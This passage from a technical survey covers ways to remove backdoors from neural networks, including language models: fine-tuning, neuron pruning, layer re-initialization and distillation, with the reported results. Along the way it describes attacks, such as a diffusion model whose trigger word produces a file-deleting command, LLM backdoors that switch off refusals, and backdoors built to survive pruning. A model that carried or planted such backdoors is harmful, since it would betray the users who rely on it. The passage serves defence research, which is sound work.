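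*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMask, an attack on a different kind of text generator. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. It is trained on text in which some words have been blanked out. In ShadowMask, the attacker also replaces some words with the trigger during training and teaches the model to turn these into a chosen text. In one version, the model responds to the word "smirked" with a command that deletes the user's files.

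One test of clean fine-tuning took a model with 139 million weights and a fully working backdoor and trained it on clean text for up to 75,000 more steps, at the same learning rate as in the original training. A harsher test explicitly taught the model to turn the trigger back into ordinary text. A real user couldn't do this without knowing the trigger, so the test measures the backdoor's resistance under conditions that favour the defender.

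Cao and colleagues conclude that their backdoor lasts longer under clean fine-tuning than one planted by simply poisoning the training data. This only compares two attacks, so the longer-lasting backdoor could still fade to a harmless level. As with the retriever, the learning rate stayed at its usual value, so the result gives little evidence about large updates.

In one of their experiments, the attacker started with a clean model and trained only about 45% of its weights. ShadowMask then needed to poison 1% of the data to reach an ASR of 100%, compared with about 0.1% when the attacker trained the whole model from scratch. This setup weakened simple data poisoning, the threat that moderate-fitting addresses, much more. The results agree with the claim that a clean pretrained model with fewer trainable weights is harder to poison. But the experiment changed both the starting point and the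 number of trainable weights, so it can't show which one mattered.

### Matching the recipe to the threat

The choice of recipe depends on which of the two ingredients, the weights or the data, the user has reason to doubt.

| Weights | Data | What to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | Trusted | Train every layer, with high peaks in the learning rate and low rates in between | The backdoor may sit in lower layers or idle neurons; accuracy suffers if data is scarce |
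| Trusted | Suspect | Train with few epochs, a low learning rate or a narrow bottleneck | Triggers that alter the whole input get through; rare but legitimate examples suffer |
| Suspect | Suspect | Replace one of them with a trusted version, then follow the matching row | A trusted version may not exist |
| Trusted | Trusted | Fine-tune normally | Trust may be misplaced |

Memory limits often lead users with suspect weights to use LoRA. Those who can't train the whole model should assume the adapted model still carries any backdoor the checkpoint had, and choose a purification method that edits the weights directly. Training the whole model is also risky, because an attacker can suppress a backdoor before release so that the user's fine-tuning reactivates it, as Jin and colleagues did with encoders.

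The two recipes conflict when both the weights and the data are suspect. Large updates on poisoned data would teach the model the new backdoor, while small updates would preserve the old one. The simplest solution is to replace the checkpoint with the official release of its base model, if the user trusts the developer. Restrained fine-tuning is then appropriate because only the data is suspect.

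If no trusted checkpoint exists, the user can fine-tune aggressively on only the examples they collected or checked themselves, then adapt the purified model to the larger, suspect dataset with restraint. This order follows from what each recipe needs, but the evidence for the combination is indirect, and one result counts against it. When Sha and colleagues retrained their purified classifier on the old trigger, it relearned the trigger in two epochs instead of seven. If the same attacker put the same trigger in both the weights and the data, a purified model might relearn the backdoor within the few epochs that restraint allows.

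A user who can reach acceptable accuracy by fine-tuning on the trusted examples alone should leave the suspect data out. Screening that data first is a poor substitute, because the screening models that Boisvert and colleagues tried missed nearly all the bad examples.

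## Pruning neurons and then fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data can't change a neuron that never responds to clean data, and some attacks put the backdoor in such neurons. Pruning deletes them, but it is hard to find the right ones among thousands without knowing the trigger.

### Deleting the idle neurons

Many networks apply a function called ReLU to each neuron's result, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Researchers call a neuron dormant when its output is zero, because it then has no effect on the answer. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) found neurons in a backdoored face-recognition network that were dormant on ordinary photographs but active on photographs with the trigger. Earlier work had found the same in a network that reads traffic signs. These networks had more neurons than the ordinary task needed, and the attacker's training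 had used the spare ones to respond to the trigger.

This led to a simple procedure:

1. Run clean validation data through the model and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Rank the neurons from least to most active.
3. Delete the least active neuron, measure clean accuracy, and repeat.
4. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, which was 4 points in the paper.
5. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

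Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where deletions have a larger effect. (A convolutional layer scans an image with many small filters, and "neuron" here means the output of one filter.)

Suppose that layer has ten neurons, clean accuracy starts at 98%, and the user allows it to fall by up to 4 percentage points. The figures below are invented.

| Neurons deleted | Clean accuracy | ASR (the user can't see this) |
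|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 100% |
| 7 | 97.8% | 1% |
| 8 | 95.2% | 1% |
| 9 | 89.0% | 1% |

Deleting the ninth neuron lowers clean accuracy below 94%, so the user restores it and leaves the other eight deleted. The first four did nothing on any input, the next three implemented the backdoor, and the eighth helped process clean inputs. The backdoor was gone after seven deletions, but the user couldn't tell because they could measure only clean accuracy. They therefore prune until accuracy drops and rely on fine-tuning to recover some of the loss.

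In the real networks, the backdoor collapsed after Liu and colleagues deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Pruning with the 4-point rule, before any fine-tuning, reduced the attack success rate to 0% for faces, 13% for spoken digits and 35% for traffic signs.

### An attacker who expects pruning

Pruning fails if the backdoor doesn't use idle neurons. Liu and colleagues built a pruning-aware attack that trains the backdoor and the ordinary task to share the same small set of neurons. The rest of the layer stays idle, so a user who prunes the least active neurons removes those and leaves the backdoor intact.

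Against this attack, the face network's attack success rate dropped only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. For the speech network, pruning until the attack success rate fell to 13% lowered clean accuracy by about 55 points instead of 4.

Fine-tuning disrupts backdoors that pruning misses because the neurons shared by the backdoor and the normal task respond to clean data. They therefore receive gradients during fine-tuning, which changes their weights. Fine-pruning combines the two steps, so it defends against backdoors in these shared neurons as well as those in neurons that are inactive on clean data, which pruning removes.

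Liu and colleagues tested this method on three backdoors. In the face network, a particular pair of sunglasses made the model identify any wearer as one chosen person. In the speech network, a noise pattern made the model classify each digit as the next one up. In the traffic-sign network, a Post-it note on a sign made the model misclassify it, with no particular wrong category chosen, which is called an untargeted attack.

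| Network | Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4%, 97.7% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% | 98.8%, 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |
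| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0%, 87.4% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points and rose on traffic signs. The face results provide little evidence about pruning because fine-tuning alone removed both backdoors. The evidence for pruning first comes from the speech network and the ordinary traffic-sign attack, where fine-tuning alone left the backdoor almost intact.

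The traffic-sign figures of 29% and 37% are less bad than they look because they use a different measure from the usual one. For an untargeted attack, Liu and colleagues define ASR as 1 minus the accuracy on triggered inputs divided by the accuracy on clean ones. An ASR of 28.8% with a clean accuracy of 87.3% means that the network correctly classified about 62% of the signs with a Post-it note on them, up from less than 1%. Every misclassification of these signs counts as a success for the attacker, including those that a clean network would also make. Even so, the network isn't safe to use if a Post-it note can still mislead it this often.

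The pruning-aware attack was designed to defeat pruning alone, not pruning followed by fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out an attacker who finds weights that fine-tuning on clean data would barely change. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, which with enough noise amounts to training from scratch.

### Better ways to find the neurons

Fine-pruning needs enough clean data to rank the neurons and then repair the network. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) tested several defences with only 500 clean images, 1% of the training set of a standard ten-class task. They looked for neurons sensitive to small changes instead of idle neurons.

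Their method, ANP, multiplies each neuron's weights by a factor slightly above or below 1 and chooses the factors that do the most damage to accuracy on clean images. A clean network treated this way makes assorted mistakes. A backdoored one tends to answer with the attacker's label, even though no trigger is present, because the changes wake up the backdoor neurons. ANP then gives every neuron a mask *m* between 0 and 1 and solves

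minimise over *m*: α *L*(*m* · *w*) + (1 − α) max over δ of *L*((*m* + δ) · *w*),

where *w* stands for the weights, *L* is the loss on clean images and δ is the most damaging change within a fixed limit. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second favours masks that leave it stable when somebody disturbs it. Neurons whose mask ends below 0.2 are deleted, and no fine-tuning follows. The method needs few images because the network has only 4,810 neurons to mask, against 11 million weights.

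The table averages the results over six attacks.

| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 12.4% | 3.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 points |
| ANP | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

Fine-pruning's results varied widely around their average. The method cut the success rates of three of the attacks to about 5% or less, but the attack that blends a faint pattern over the whole image still worked 65% of the time. Fine-pruning also took 24 minutes, while ANP took 4.

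Sensitivity is still an indirect sign of a backdoor neuron. A direct sign is how much the neuron's activation changes when the trigger appears, but a user can't measure that without the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) measures this change and finds that methods using only clean data identify a limited share of the neurons whose activations change most.

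The size of a neuron's weights can also help identify a backdoor. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, deleted filters one at a time from backdoored networks and measured how much each deletion reduced clean accuracy and weakened the backdoor. Some filters mattered to both, which contradicts fine-pruning's assumption that clean and backdoor behavior depend on separate neurons. Training usually shrinks weights that contribute little, so a filter's size roughly tracks its usefulness. Backdoor filters, however, had large weights relative to their contribution to the ordinary task.

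The MNP method has three steps. It first trains a copy of the network to do badly on clean images, which shrinks the ordinary neurons faster than the backdoor ones. It then looks for large filters whose removal barely affects this copy. Finally, it returns to the original network and marks the filters needed for accuracy on clean images, so that they are not pruned. In the main tests, it deleted 30 filters from each network.

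Over ten attacks, MNP reduced the average ASR from about 99% to 4.0%, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. (The paper gives 2.19 points, but its average for the undefended networks doesn't match its rows.) Two of the more sophisticated attacks still had ASRs of 20% and 10%. MNP was less effective when the attacker had poisoned few examples. With 250 poisoned images and an attack that shifts every class to the next one, ASR fell only from 64% to 44%. The method also assumes that training penalised large weights, but the attacker controls training.

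In the same comparison, fine-pruning left an average ASR of 60% and cost 8.5 points of clean accuracy. On all five attacks that the two papers share, it left a higher ASR here than in Wu and Wang's tests, although both used the same amount of clean data. Much therefore depends on who sets up fine-pruning, which is a reason for caution about any single figure for how well it works. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) also acknowledges that fine-tuning defences have generally outperformed pruning ones.

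### Critical neurons in language models

Crude pruning doesn't transfer well to language models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed parts of backdoored models by simple rules, without looking for the backdoor first, and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 0.25. For backdoors that switch off refusals, removing half the attention heads cut the attack success rate (ASR) from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their MMLU score. For backdoors that turn the model's tone negative, removing half of a component cut ASR from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU fell from 0.58 to 0.44. At 90% removal, these models scored no better than guessing, and the measured ASR rose to between 61% and 81%.

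*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (July 2026) introduces DeCNIP, a more precise method that targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. DeCNIP first searches for a short string that makes the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones, using gradients to choose which tokens to swap, much as Patronus does. It then records each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with the string, harmful requests without it, and harmless requests without it.

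A neuron counts as critical if its activation rises by more than η and by more than a fraction λ of its normal value. In most parts of the layer, a neuron also counts if its activation changes sign and moves by more than η. For one of the models, η is 1 and λ is 0.25:

| Normal activation | With the string | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.5 | Critical: up by 1.5, or 75% |
| 6.0 | 7.2 | Not critical: up by 1.2, but only 20% |
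| −0.4 | 0.9 | Critical: changes sign and moves by 1.3 |

DeCNIP multiplies the weights of critical neurons by a small damping factor instead of deleting the neurons. On average, it modified about 0.1% of a model's neurons.

The researchers used 712 harmful requests to test the method on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each backdoored in four ways. The average attack success rate fell from 65% to about 3%, while the seven rival defences left it between 23% and 52%. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 57% to 7%.

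The paper reports an average loss of about 3% in ordinary ability, but the loss was uneven. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's conversation score fell from 8.23 to 7.41 out of 10, while the share of programming problems it solved barely changed (74.8% to 73.4%). Rival methods could do far more damage. Safety fine-tuning reduced the same model's attack success rate to 1.2%, but the model then solved only 0.4% of the programming problems.

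The damping factor needs to be chosen carefully, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 48% of the programming problems with a factor of 0.1 but under 5% with 0.01. The paper lists 0.01 among its settings in one place and calls 0.1 its default in another. The main results match 0.1.

The search is the weaker part of the method. The strings it found were mostly gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers, yet they worked about as well. Hughes and colleagues found that searches of this kind never recovered the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, strings that break a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. Damping the neurons behind such a string did disable the planted triggers in DeCNIP's tests, so the search may not need to find the exact trigger. But this gives little reason to expect the method to find a backdoor that issues a command or inserts a security hole. The search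 also kept only strings that reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate, which a real user wouldn't know. The DeCNIP paper reports no test against an attacker who knows the method.

### When pruning fails

The clearest failures come from backdoors that use the same neurons as the model's normal task. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested one in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, by pruning the least active neurons until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. In three settings, the attack success rate didn't change. The largest drop in the others was 28 points, with a standard error of 27, so it could easily be chance.

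They did not run the fine-tuning step, which they expected to restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. Liu and colleagues' argument suggests fine-tuning could remove it, because clean fine-tuning can change shared neurons. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) supports the expectation that the backdoor would survive, at least for its own attack on an image model. Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points there and did not remove the backdoor, whose neurons were active on clean images. The failed pruning in the 2026 retriever test was different because it removed the weights closest to zero, not the idle neurons.

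Pruning can also remove abilities that the user wanted to keep. A neuron looks idle if the user's clean data don't activate it, even if it matters for other inputs. Someone who prunes a multilingual model using only English film reviews may delete neurons that handle French, and testing on the reviews won't reveal the loss. Fine-tuning on the same reviews won't restore the model's French.

Current practice doesn't remove this risk. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* tests fine-pruning on models that describe images. It tries pruning between 10% and 95% of the neurons, picks the largest share that lowers a single task score by no more than 2.5%, and then fine-tunes for two epochs on 1,000 clean examples. This is reasonable for a model with one task, but a user who wants an encoder for several tasks should include clean data from each of them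 when ranking neurons and apply the stopping rule to each task's accuracy separately.

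## Re-initializing part of the network

Pruning depends on picking the right neurons. Re-initialization avoids that choice by resetting one or more whole layers to random values and retraining them on clean data, but the user still has to decide which layers to reset.

### Why relearning can break a backdoor

In a backdoored network, the lower layers respond to the trigger, the upper layers turn that response into the representation the attacker wants, and the head maps that representation to a label. Re-initializing a layer interrupts this sequence, and retraining on clean data rebuilds only the connections that ordinary inputs need.

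*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that fine-tuning on clean data tends to leave the weights in what it calls a "backdoor region", where the backdoor still works. Resetting weights moves them away from their old position.

The depth of the reset matters because the layers below it keep the attacker's weights. If the part the user keeps, *g*, already maps triggered images close to the attacker's target, as a *BadEncoder* encoder does, then retraining the reset part, *h*, cannot teach it to distinguish triggered images from the target. The reset therefore has to include the layers where triggered images begin to look like the target, or the later training has to change *g* as well.

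Re-initializing lower layers also harms the model more than re-initializing upper ones. In an image network, the lower layers detect edges and textures that every task uses, and the network learned to detect them from far more data than the user has. The upper layers are more specific to the task and easier to relearn.

### Backdoors from a few poisoned examples

The simplest layer to reset is the head. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tested this on image classifiers backdoored through poisoned training data. The defender wanted to keep using the classifier for its original task and had a small clean dataset for that task.

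They first tried fine-tuning without any reset, and the result depended on how much of the attacker's data was poisoned. When the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the images, simply retraining the head on clean data cut the attack success rate (ASR) below 5%. At lower poisoning rates this failed almost completely. Over four attacks that poisoned 1% or 0.5% of the data, the average ASR was 89.9% before treatment, 90.9% after retraining the head and 74.4% after fine-tuning the whole network. (The learning rates for the whole network were 0.01 to 0.03, well below the peaks of super-fine-tuning.)

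A backdoor learned from fewer poisoned examples is harder to remove, and Min and colleagues explain this by looking at the representations. With 10% of the data poisoned, triggered images formed their own cluster, so a retrained head could separate them from the target class. With 1% poisoned, they were mixed in with genuine images of the target class, and a retrained head could not separate them. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot for one attack, and such plots can distort distances, but it agrees with the failure of head retraining in the other attacks.

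### Resetting the head

If the representations are the problem, the user has to move them. Min and colleagues tried two ways of doing so, both of which start by giving the head random weights:

- FT-init then trains the whole network, including the new head.
- FE-tuning freezes the random head and trains only the feature extractor, the layers below it.

FE-tuning changes the representations more than FT-init does. In FT-init, the head can adapt to the representations, so they don't have to move much. In FE-tuning, the head is random and can't adapt, so the feature extractor has to move the representations of each class to the region that the head happens to assign to that class. Having to fit the features to a poor, random head also explains why FE-tuning loses accuracy.

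### Feature shift tuning

Their third method, feature shift tuning (FST), also resets the head and trains everything, but it pushes the new head away from the old one. If θ stands for the feature extractor's weights, *w* for the new head's weights and *w*ᵒʳⁱ for the original head's, FST solves

minimise over θ and *w*: average of *L*(*f*(*w*; φ(θ; *x*)), *y*) + α⟨*w*, *w*ᵒʳⁱ⟩, subject to ‖*w*‖ = ‖*w*ᵒʳⁱ‖.

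The first term is the ordinary task loss, which keeps the classifier accurate. The feature extractor φ turns a clean image *x* into a representation, the head *f* turns that into a prediction, and *L* measures how far the prediction is from the correct label *y*.

The second term is the inner product of the two heads, the sum of each new weight times its original counterpart. It is large when the heads point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. α sets how strongly this term counts relative to the task loss.

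The constraint keeps the new head the same length as the old one. Suppose the old head *w*ᵒʳⁱ has only two weights, (3, 4), so its length is 5. Its inner product with a new head of (3, 4) is 25, with (4, −3) is 0 and with (−3, −4) is −25. With α = 0.2, these add 5, 0 and −5 to the loss. Without the constraint, training could reach (−300, −400), which has the same direction as (−3, −4) but subtracts 500 from the loss. Lengthening the head would then reduce the loss more than classifying images correctly. FST prevents this by rescaling *w* to the old length after every training step.

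The penalty applies only to the head, but it also changes the feature extractor. Once the head's weights point in a new direction, the task loss can stay low only if the feature extractor shifts the features of clean images to match. The clean data contains no triggered images, so nothing in training moves their features to the target class's new position. In plots made after FST, the triggered images had separated from the target class. Min and colleagues would have preferred to push triggered and clean features apart directly, but that requires the trigger, so they push the new head away from the old one instead.

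The table gives average results over several attacks, most of which poisoned 5% of the data or less. Each cell shows ASR, then clean accuracy.

| Task and network | No defence | FT-init | FE-tuning | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object, ResNet-18 | 87.8%, 94.1% | 43.9%, 93.4% | 11.8%, 91.5% | 0.5%, 93.1% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 82.1%, 97.4% | 67.0%, 97.3% | 43.9%, 95.2% | 0.4%, 96.2% |
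| 100 kinds of object, Swin Transformer | 87.4%, 85.4% | 0.4%, 80.3% | 0.3%, 72.3% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| 200 kinds of object, Swin Transformer | 95.4%, 85.2% | 1.9%, 80.4% | 0.0%, 71.5% | 0.2%, 79.7% |

(The paper prints an average ASR of 32.56% for FE-tuning on 100 kinds of object, but its rows average 0.33%, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.)

FST was the only method that worked in all four rows. FT-init was unreliable on the smaller network. On the ten-class task, its ASR ranged from under 1% to 96% depending on the attack. On traffic signs, the ASR of both FT-init and FE-tuning rose during training, although the training data was clean. Min and colleagues interpret this as the network recovering its old backdoor features, which is a risk whenever a reset leaves the layers below it intact.

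On the Swin Transformer, resetting the head was enough without the penalty. Min and colleagues attribute this to the larger model and dataset. Another possible reason is that the ResNet-18 models learned the backdoor while training from scratch, whereas the Swin models started from clean pretrained weights and were fine-tuned on poisoned data for only ten epochs. A backdoor learned that briefly may depend more on the head. FST lowered accuracy on these larger models by 5 to 6 points, which Min and colleagues call "slight", though many users would disagree.

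FST needs little data and computing time. On the ten-class task it used 1,000 clean images and 10 epochs, compared with 100 epochs for FT-init and FE-tuning, and it kept the ASR below 2% even with 50 images. But it needs some adjustment for each architecture. VGG19's head has several layers, and applying FST to only the last one failed, while extending the penalty to all of them reduced the average ASR to 6.2%.

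Min and colleagues also tested attacks designed to keep triggered and clean representations mixed together. On the ten-class task, FST reduced the ASR of one such attack from 83.0% to 1.4%. However, that attack was designed with other defences in mind. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) tries to reactivate the backdoors in purified models, including models purified with FST.

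### How many encoder layers to reset

FST needs the original head, which users who download an encoder usually don't have. They add a new head for their own task anyway, so resetting the head provides no extra protection, as Sha and colleagues found with *BadEncoder*. Users therefore have to decide how many of the encoder's own layers to reset.

The most direct experiment comes from *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024), which introduces an encoder attack called TransTroj. The researchers backdoored a ResNet-18 encoder, reset the last zero to eight of its 17 convolutional layers, and fine-tuned it to recognise breeds of cat and dog, with the Samoyed as the attacker's target. They averaged the results over 100 trials. The attack success rate stayed high until they reset the last four layers, when it fell from 99.7% to 32.9% and clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 79.5%.

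The paper concludes that re-initialization can't balance security and usefulness. Its researchers had an interest in showing that their attack survives, but losing nine points of accuracy is too much for a user who still faces an ASR of 33%. Re-initialization may work less well against TransTroj than against other attacks, because TransTroj first adjusts its trigger until even a clean encoder places triggered images near the target. Part of the attack therefore relies on ordinary features that the user wants to keep and that the remaining layers may still carry.

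Re-initialization works differently against other attacks and in other networks. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021), which introduced the NeuBA attack, tested resetting some of the top layers of two encoders before fine-tuning them. In BERT, clean accuracy barely changed and the backdoor weakened unevenly. For spam detection, the two attack success rates (one for each label) fell from 99.2% to 26.7% and from 92.5% to 1.9%. For offensive posts, one rate fell only from 91.9% to 75.9%. In VGGNet, an image network, the reset had almost no effect, and nearly every attack success rate stayed at 100%. The researchers infer that BERT stored the backdoor mainly in its top layers and VGGNet stored it lower down.

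BERT can also store a backdoor in its lower layers. Zhao and colleagues used re-initialization as a baseline for Patronus, testing BERT models with one of three backdoors on nine text tasks. The table shows their results averaged over the tasks. A clean BERT has an average ASR of 11.5% on the same tasks.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR after re-initialization |
|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 45.2% | 35.0% |
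| POR, first version | 90.3% | 86.5% |
| POR, second version | 91.0% | 80.7% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 points. On offensive posts, the NeuBA backdoor worked better after the reset (96.7%) than before it (87.9%).

*UOR* (2023), which presents another attack on language encoders, also found that resetting a layer didn't work. It suggests that changing the higher layers only alters the output representations, while the earlier layers still connect the trigger to them. If so, resetting the top layers should do even less against Li and colleagues' layerwise poisoning, which plants the backdoor in the first layers.

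None of these results gives a rule for choosing how many layers to reset, and clean accuracy doesn't help with the choice. A user with a trusted reference model can copy its weights into the reset layers instead of using random numbers, which avoids having to relearn those layers from a small dataset.

### Resetting part of every layer

Since the backdoor may be at any depth, the user can instead reset some of the weights throughout the network. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) re-initializes only the neurons that seem to be involved in the backdoor. It then trains the network on clean data with a penalty that pushes these neurons away from their old weights, much as FST does with the head. This should preserve more of the network's ordinary ability than resetting whole layers, but it again depends on finding the right neurons.

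*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) avoids that search by randomly choosing which weights to re-initialize. It makes a copy of the suspect model, called the student, and re-initializes a share of the weights in each layer. The student then learns to imitate the suspect model, called the teacher, on clean data, a process known as distillation. This needs no labels because the student learns from the teacher's outputs instead. The share differs between layers because backdoor neurons are spread unevenly across them, in a way that depends on the network and the data. A larger share is more likely to break the backdoor but leaves the student with more to relearn.

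### Distilling a completely fresh encoder

At the extreme, the user resets every weight. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes MIMIC, which trains a student that starts from random weights to imitate a suspect encoder. The student has no weights from the attacker, so anything malicious in it must come from what it learns from the suspect encoder.

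The student can still learn the backdoor from the teacher. When Han and colleagues trained the student on a clean training set, mainly to reproduce the teacher's output vectors, the attack still succeeded 69.0% of the time. MIMIC therefore tries to control which knowledge the student copies from the teacher.

It does this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

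*I*(*X*; *Z*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Z*),

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* and *H*(*X*|*Z*) is what remains once *Z* is known. If *X* is a fair coin toss and *Z* records the result, the mutual information is 1 bit. If *Z* is an unrelated toss, it is 0.

For each layer of the teacher, MIMIC trains a small network to estimate the mutual information *m* between that layer's output and the encoder's final representation, using clean images. It turns these estimates into weights:

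β = α₀ + α₁ (*m* − mean of *m*) / (standard deviation of *m*).

As a made-up example, suppose four layers have estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with α₀ = 1 and α₁ = 0.5. The weights are then about 0.33, 0.78, 1.22 and 1.67, so the student copies the last layer about five times as strongly as the first.

The student then minimises the sum of three losses. The first is the cosine distance between the student's and teacher's representations of the same clean image. The second is the contrastive loss used in pretraining, which pulls together the representations of two altered versions of one image and pushes apart those of different images. The third, which uses the weights β, compares heat maps of where each layer responds most strongly in the image. Han and colleagues expect the heat maps to steer the student towards the content of the image because the backdoor is inactive on clean inputs.

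The mutual information step probably does little more than make the student emphasize later layers. Han and colleagues prove that mutual information with the final representation never falls from one layer to the next. But this follows from each layer computing its output from the previous one, so it is true of clean and backdoored encoders alike. Removing the step raised the ASR, which suggests that emphasizing later layers helps, but a fixed schedule might work as well.

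### How MIMIC compares with other defences

Han and colleagues tested ResNet-18 encoders backdoored with *BadEncoder* or BASSL, an attack that poisons unlabelled pretraining images. For each attack, they built six classifiers on the encoders. They gave every defence 2,000 clean images, which they describe as 4% of the pretraining data.

They adapted seven existing defences, most of them designed for classifiers. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model and uses it as a teacher. MOTH searches for triggers and unlearns them. The DECREE entry in the table unlearns the trigger that DECREE recovers. MEDIC, like MIMIC, copies the suspect model into a fresh network.

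| Defence | *BadEncoder*: ASR | *BadEncoder*: clean accuracy | BASSL: ASR | BASSL: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 76.3% | 50.7% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 17.5% | 68.2% | 16.9% | 70.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 21.0% | 69.6% | 20.5% | 70.4% |
| NAD | 18.7% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 70.8% |
| ANP | 32.5% | 69.3% | 13.7% | 70.7% |
| MOTH | 24.6% | 59.2% | 19.3% | 63.2% |
| DECREE | 78.1% | 68.7% | 14.7% | 65.9% |
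| MEDIC | 14.0% | 65.8% | 10.6% | 66.3% |
| MIMIC | 8.1% | 76.8% | 9.8% | 74.5% |

MIMIC had the lowest average ASR and the highest accuracy against both attacks. MEDIC had the second-lowest ASR, which suggests that much of the protection comes from starting with random weights. MEDIC's accuracy was 8 to 11 points lower than MIMIC's, so MIMIC's main advantage may be that its student learns more from the same images. The DECREE row shows that a trigger good enough to detect a backdoor may not be good enough to remove it.

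MIMIC's remaining ASR of 8 to 10% may mean that it removes the backdoor almost completely. Han and colleagues say that a clean classifier makes similar mistakes on triggered images. Jia and colleagues' clean baseline is consistent with this, but the MIMIC results don't include a clean baseline.

The claim that MIMIC loses no accuracy against *BadEncoder* is true only on average. Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on four of the six classifiers, and gains of about 7 points on the two that read house numbers offset those losses. The paper's evidence on clean encoders is unusable. After MIMIC, three clean encoders score 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32%, exactly the figures the paper gives for the backdoored ones. Two different sets of encoders are very unlikely to match to the second decimal on every task, so one set of figures was probably copied by mistake.

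When Han and colleagues applied MIMIC to ordinary classifiers, the attack success rate fell from 100% to under 6%, but accuracy fell by about 6 points. They attribute the accuracy loss to the student model, which starts untrained and has to relearn everything.

That burden grows with the size of the encoder. MIMIC's tests used a small network and small images. For an encoder pretrained on 400 million images, 4% would be 16 million, and the developer may never have published the dataset. A fixed few thousand images might be enough, but that isn't a safe assumption for a large model. Distilling a fresh encoder at that scale comes close to the pretraining that the user couldn't afford.

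A student with entirely random weights can still inherit a backdoor if the attacker built it into the architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers and connections. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) planted one in a classifier for German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The backdoor still worked after many epochs, while a BadNets backdoor slowly faded. MIMIC gives its student the same architecture as the suspect, so it would copy such a backdoor. The user can avoid this by building the student from a trusted library's standard version of the architecture instead of the code that came with the checkpoint.

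## Pulling the weights toward a trusted reference

A user with a trusted reference can also move all of the suspect model's weights back toward it, instead of resetting a few layers. Running the reference itself would be safer, but it usually lacks the ability the user downloaded the suspect model for.

*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much accuracy a user can lose by having little labelled data. BERT fine-tuned on all the film reviews in SST-2 classifies 92.3% of new reviews correctly, while the official BERT fine-tuned on only 64 labelled reviews gets 76.1%. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the figures are 91.6% and 50.0%, the latter no better than guessing. A fine-tuned checkpoint from an untrusted source can provide the missing accuracy, but it may contain a backdoor.

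### Adding a penalty for distance

The general way to combine the two models is to fine-tune the suspect on clean data while penalising its distance from the reference:

minimise over *w*: *L*(*w*) + λ‖*w* − *w*ʳᵉᶠ‖²,

where *L* is the loss on the clean task and ‖*w* − *w*ʳᵉᶠ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights. FST's penalty pushes the head away from its suspect values, while this one pulls every weight toward a known destination. With λ = 0 it is ordinary fine-tuning, and with a very large λ it returns the reference.

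In the small model from the discussion of learning rates, *s* = *a* · *x* + *b* · *t*, clean fine-tuning alone doesn't change the trigger's weight *b*, but the penalty pulls it toward its reference value. Each step multiplies the gap between *b* and that value by 1 − 2ελ, where ε is the learning rate. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 1, the gap shrinks by 2% per step, and less than 2% of it is left after 200 steps.

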